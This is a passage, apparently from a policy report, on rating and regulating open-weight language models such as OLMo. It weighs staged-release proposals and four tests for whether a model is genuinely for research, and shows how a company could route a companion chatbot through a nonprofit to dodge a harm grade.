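Proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly move towards judging models by capability. Özcan and colleagues object to treating all open-weight models alike. Among the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, and their developers had very different aims. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers of advanced models open them in stages, as they demonstrate that the models are safe.

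The proposal's effect on OLMo would depend on what "safety" means. If developers had to show that their models refuse harmful requests, Ai2 could not have released OLMo as it was. OLMo would probably have passed easily if Ai2 had to show only that the weights could not do much damage. This second definition suits open weights better because users can remove refusals. In any case, the proposal is aimed at far more capable models.

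Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. An open model better than all of them would need the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One at the same level would need standardized tests, and one far below it would need only the lighter treatment described earlier.

Among rating bodies, MLCommons has come closest to handling these models, by listing bare models and AI systems separately. Those lists show what the testers connected to the model, but not what the weights could do or whether the developer tried to make them safe. None of these proposals settles how to label a weak chat model whose developer deliberately left out safety tuning.

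### Testing whether a model is really for research

An exemption or a research notice needs some way to check the developer's claim. A rating body could look for public data and code, a stated research scope, the absence of a consumer chat service and a capability below some threshold. OLMo 7B 0724 Instruct would probably pass all of these tests, but each of them can give the wrong answer:

| Test | A product that could pass | A research model that could fail |
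|---|---|---|
| Data and code are public | A fully open model that its developer also sells support for | A medical model trained on private patient records |
| Documentation states a research scope | Any chatbot with the right sentence in its model card | An old university model with no model card |
| Developer runs no consumer chat service | A model sold only to other businesses | A model with a free public demo |
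| Capability is below a threshold | A weak companion chatbot | A very large model built to study how such models work |

Public data and code are probably the best evidence. They are harder to fake than a sentence in a model card, because a company would have to reveal its methods to competitors and its training data to copyright owners. Checking the release takes some work, though, since a developer could publish only part of the data or a different version of it. The rating body could ask an outside group to repeat a small part of the training and see whether the results match.

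Openness still doesn't prove that a model is for research. Olmo 3 is as open as the graded model, and Ai2 has promoted it for business use. Openness also has little to do with danger, since a fully open model can be just as useful to an attacker as one whose training data is secret.

A model's stated scope is more useful if the rating body reads it together with the developer's advertising, as the FDA does with the products it regulates. A developer that writes "for research" in the model card and "ready for your customers" on its website would fail. This check would catch careless companies, but a more careful one could avoid it by leaving the advertising to a reseller.

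The ban on consumer chat services is easy to check, but the rating body must decide what counts as one. A laboratory may put a demo online so that other scientists can try its model without an expensive computer, and some visitors will be ordinary people. A limit on the number of users might distinguish a demo from a product, but anyone could still run the weights elsewhere. The rating body can also rate a demo separately as a deployed system, which would protect its visitors without changing the status of the weights.

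A capability threshold is the only one of these tests that deals directly with what an attacker could do. Training compute is easier to measure than capability, but the European Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy". When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the Commission's method doesn't count the compute used to train the large one, so the small model can be considerably more capable than one would expect from its official figure. A threshold relative to the best models would also rise every year, and a model that failed today might pass later without having changed.

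Requiring a model to pass all four tests would stop most false claims, but a determined company could still get around them. Suppose a company wants to sell a companion chatbot without getting a harm grade. It sets up a nonprofit, which trains a small model, publishes the data and code, and describes the model as a tool for studying emotional conversation. The nonprofit runs no chat service. The company then puts the model into its app and advertises it to lonely people. The model passes every test, and a reviewer would notice the connection only by checking who funds the nonprofit. If the rating body also graded every deployed system, the app would get a harm grade even if the weights were exempt.
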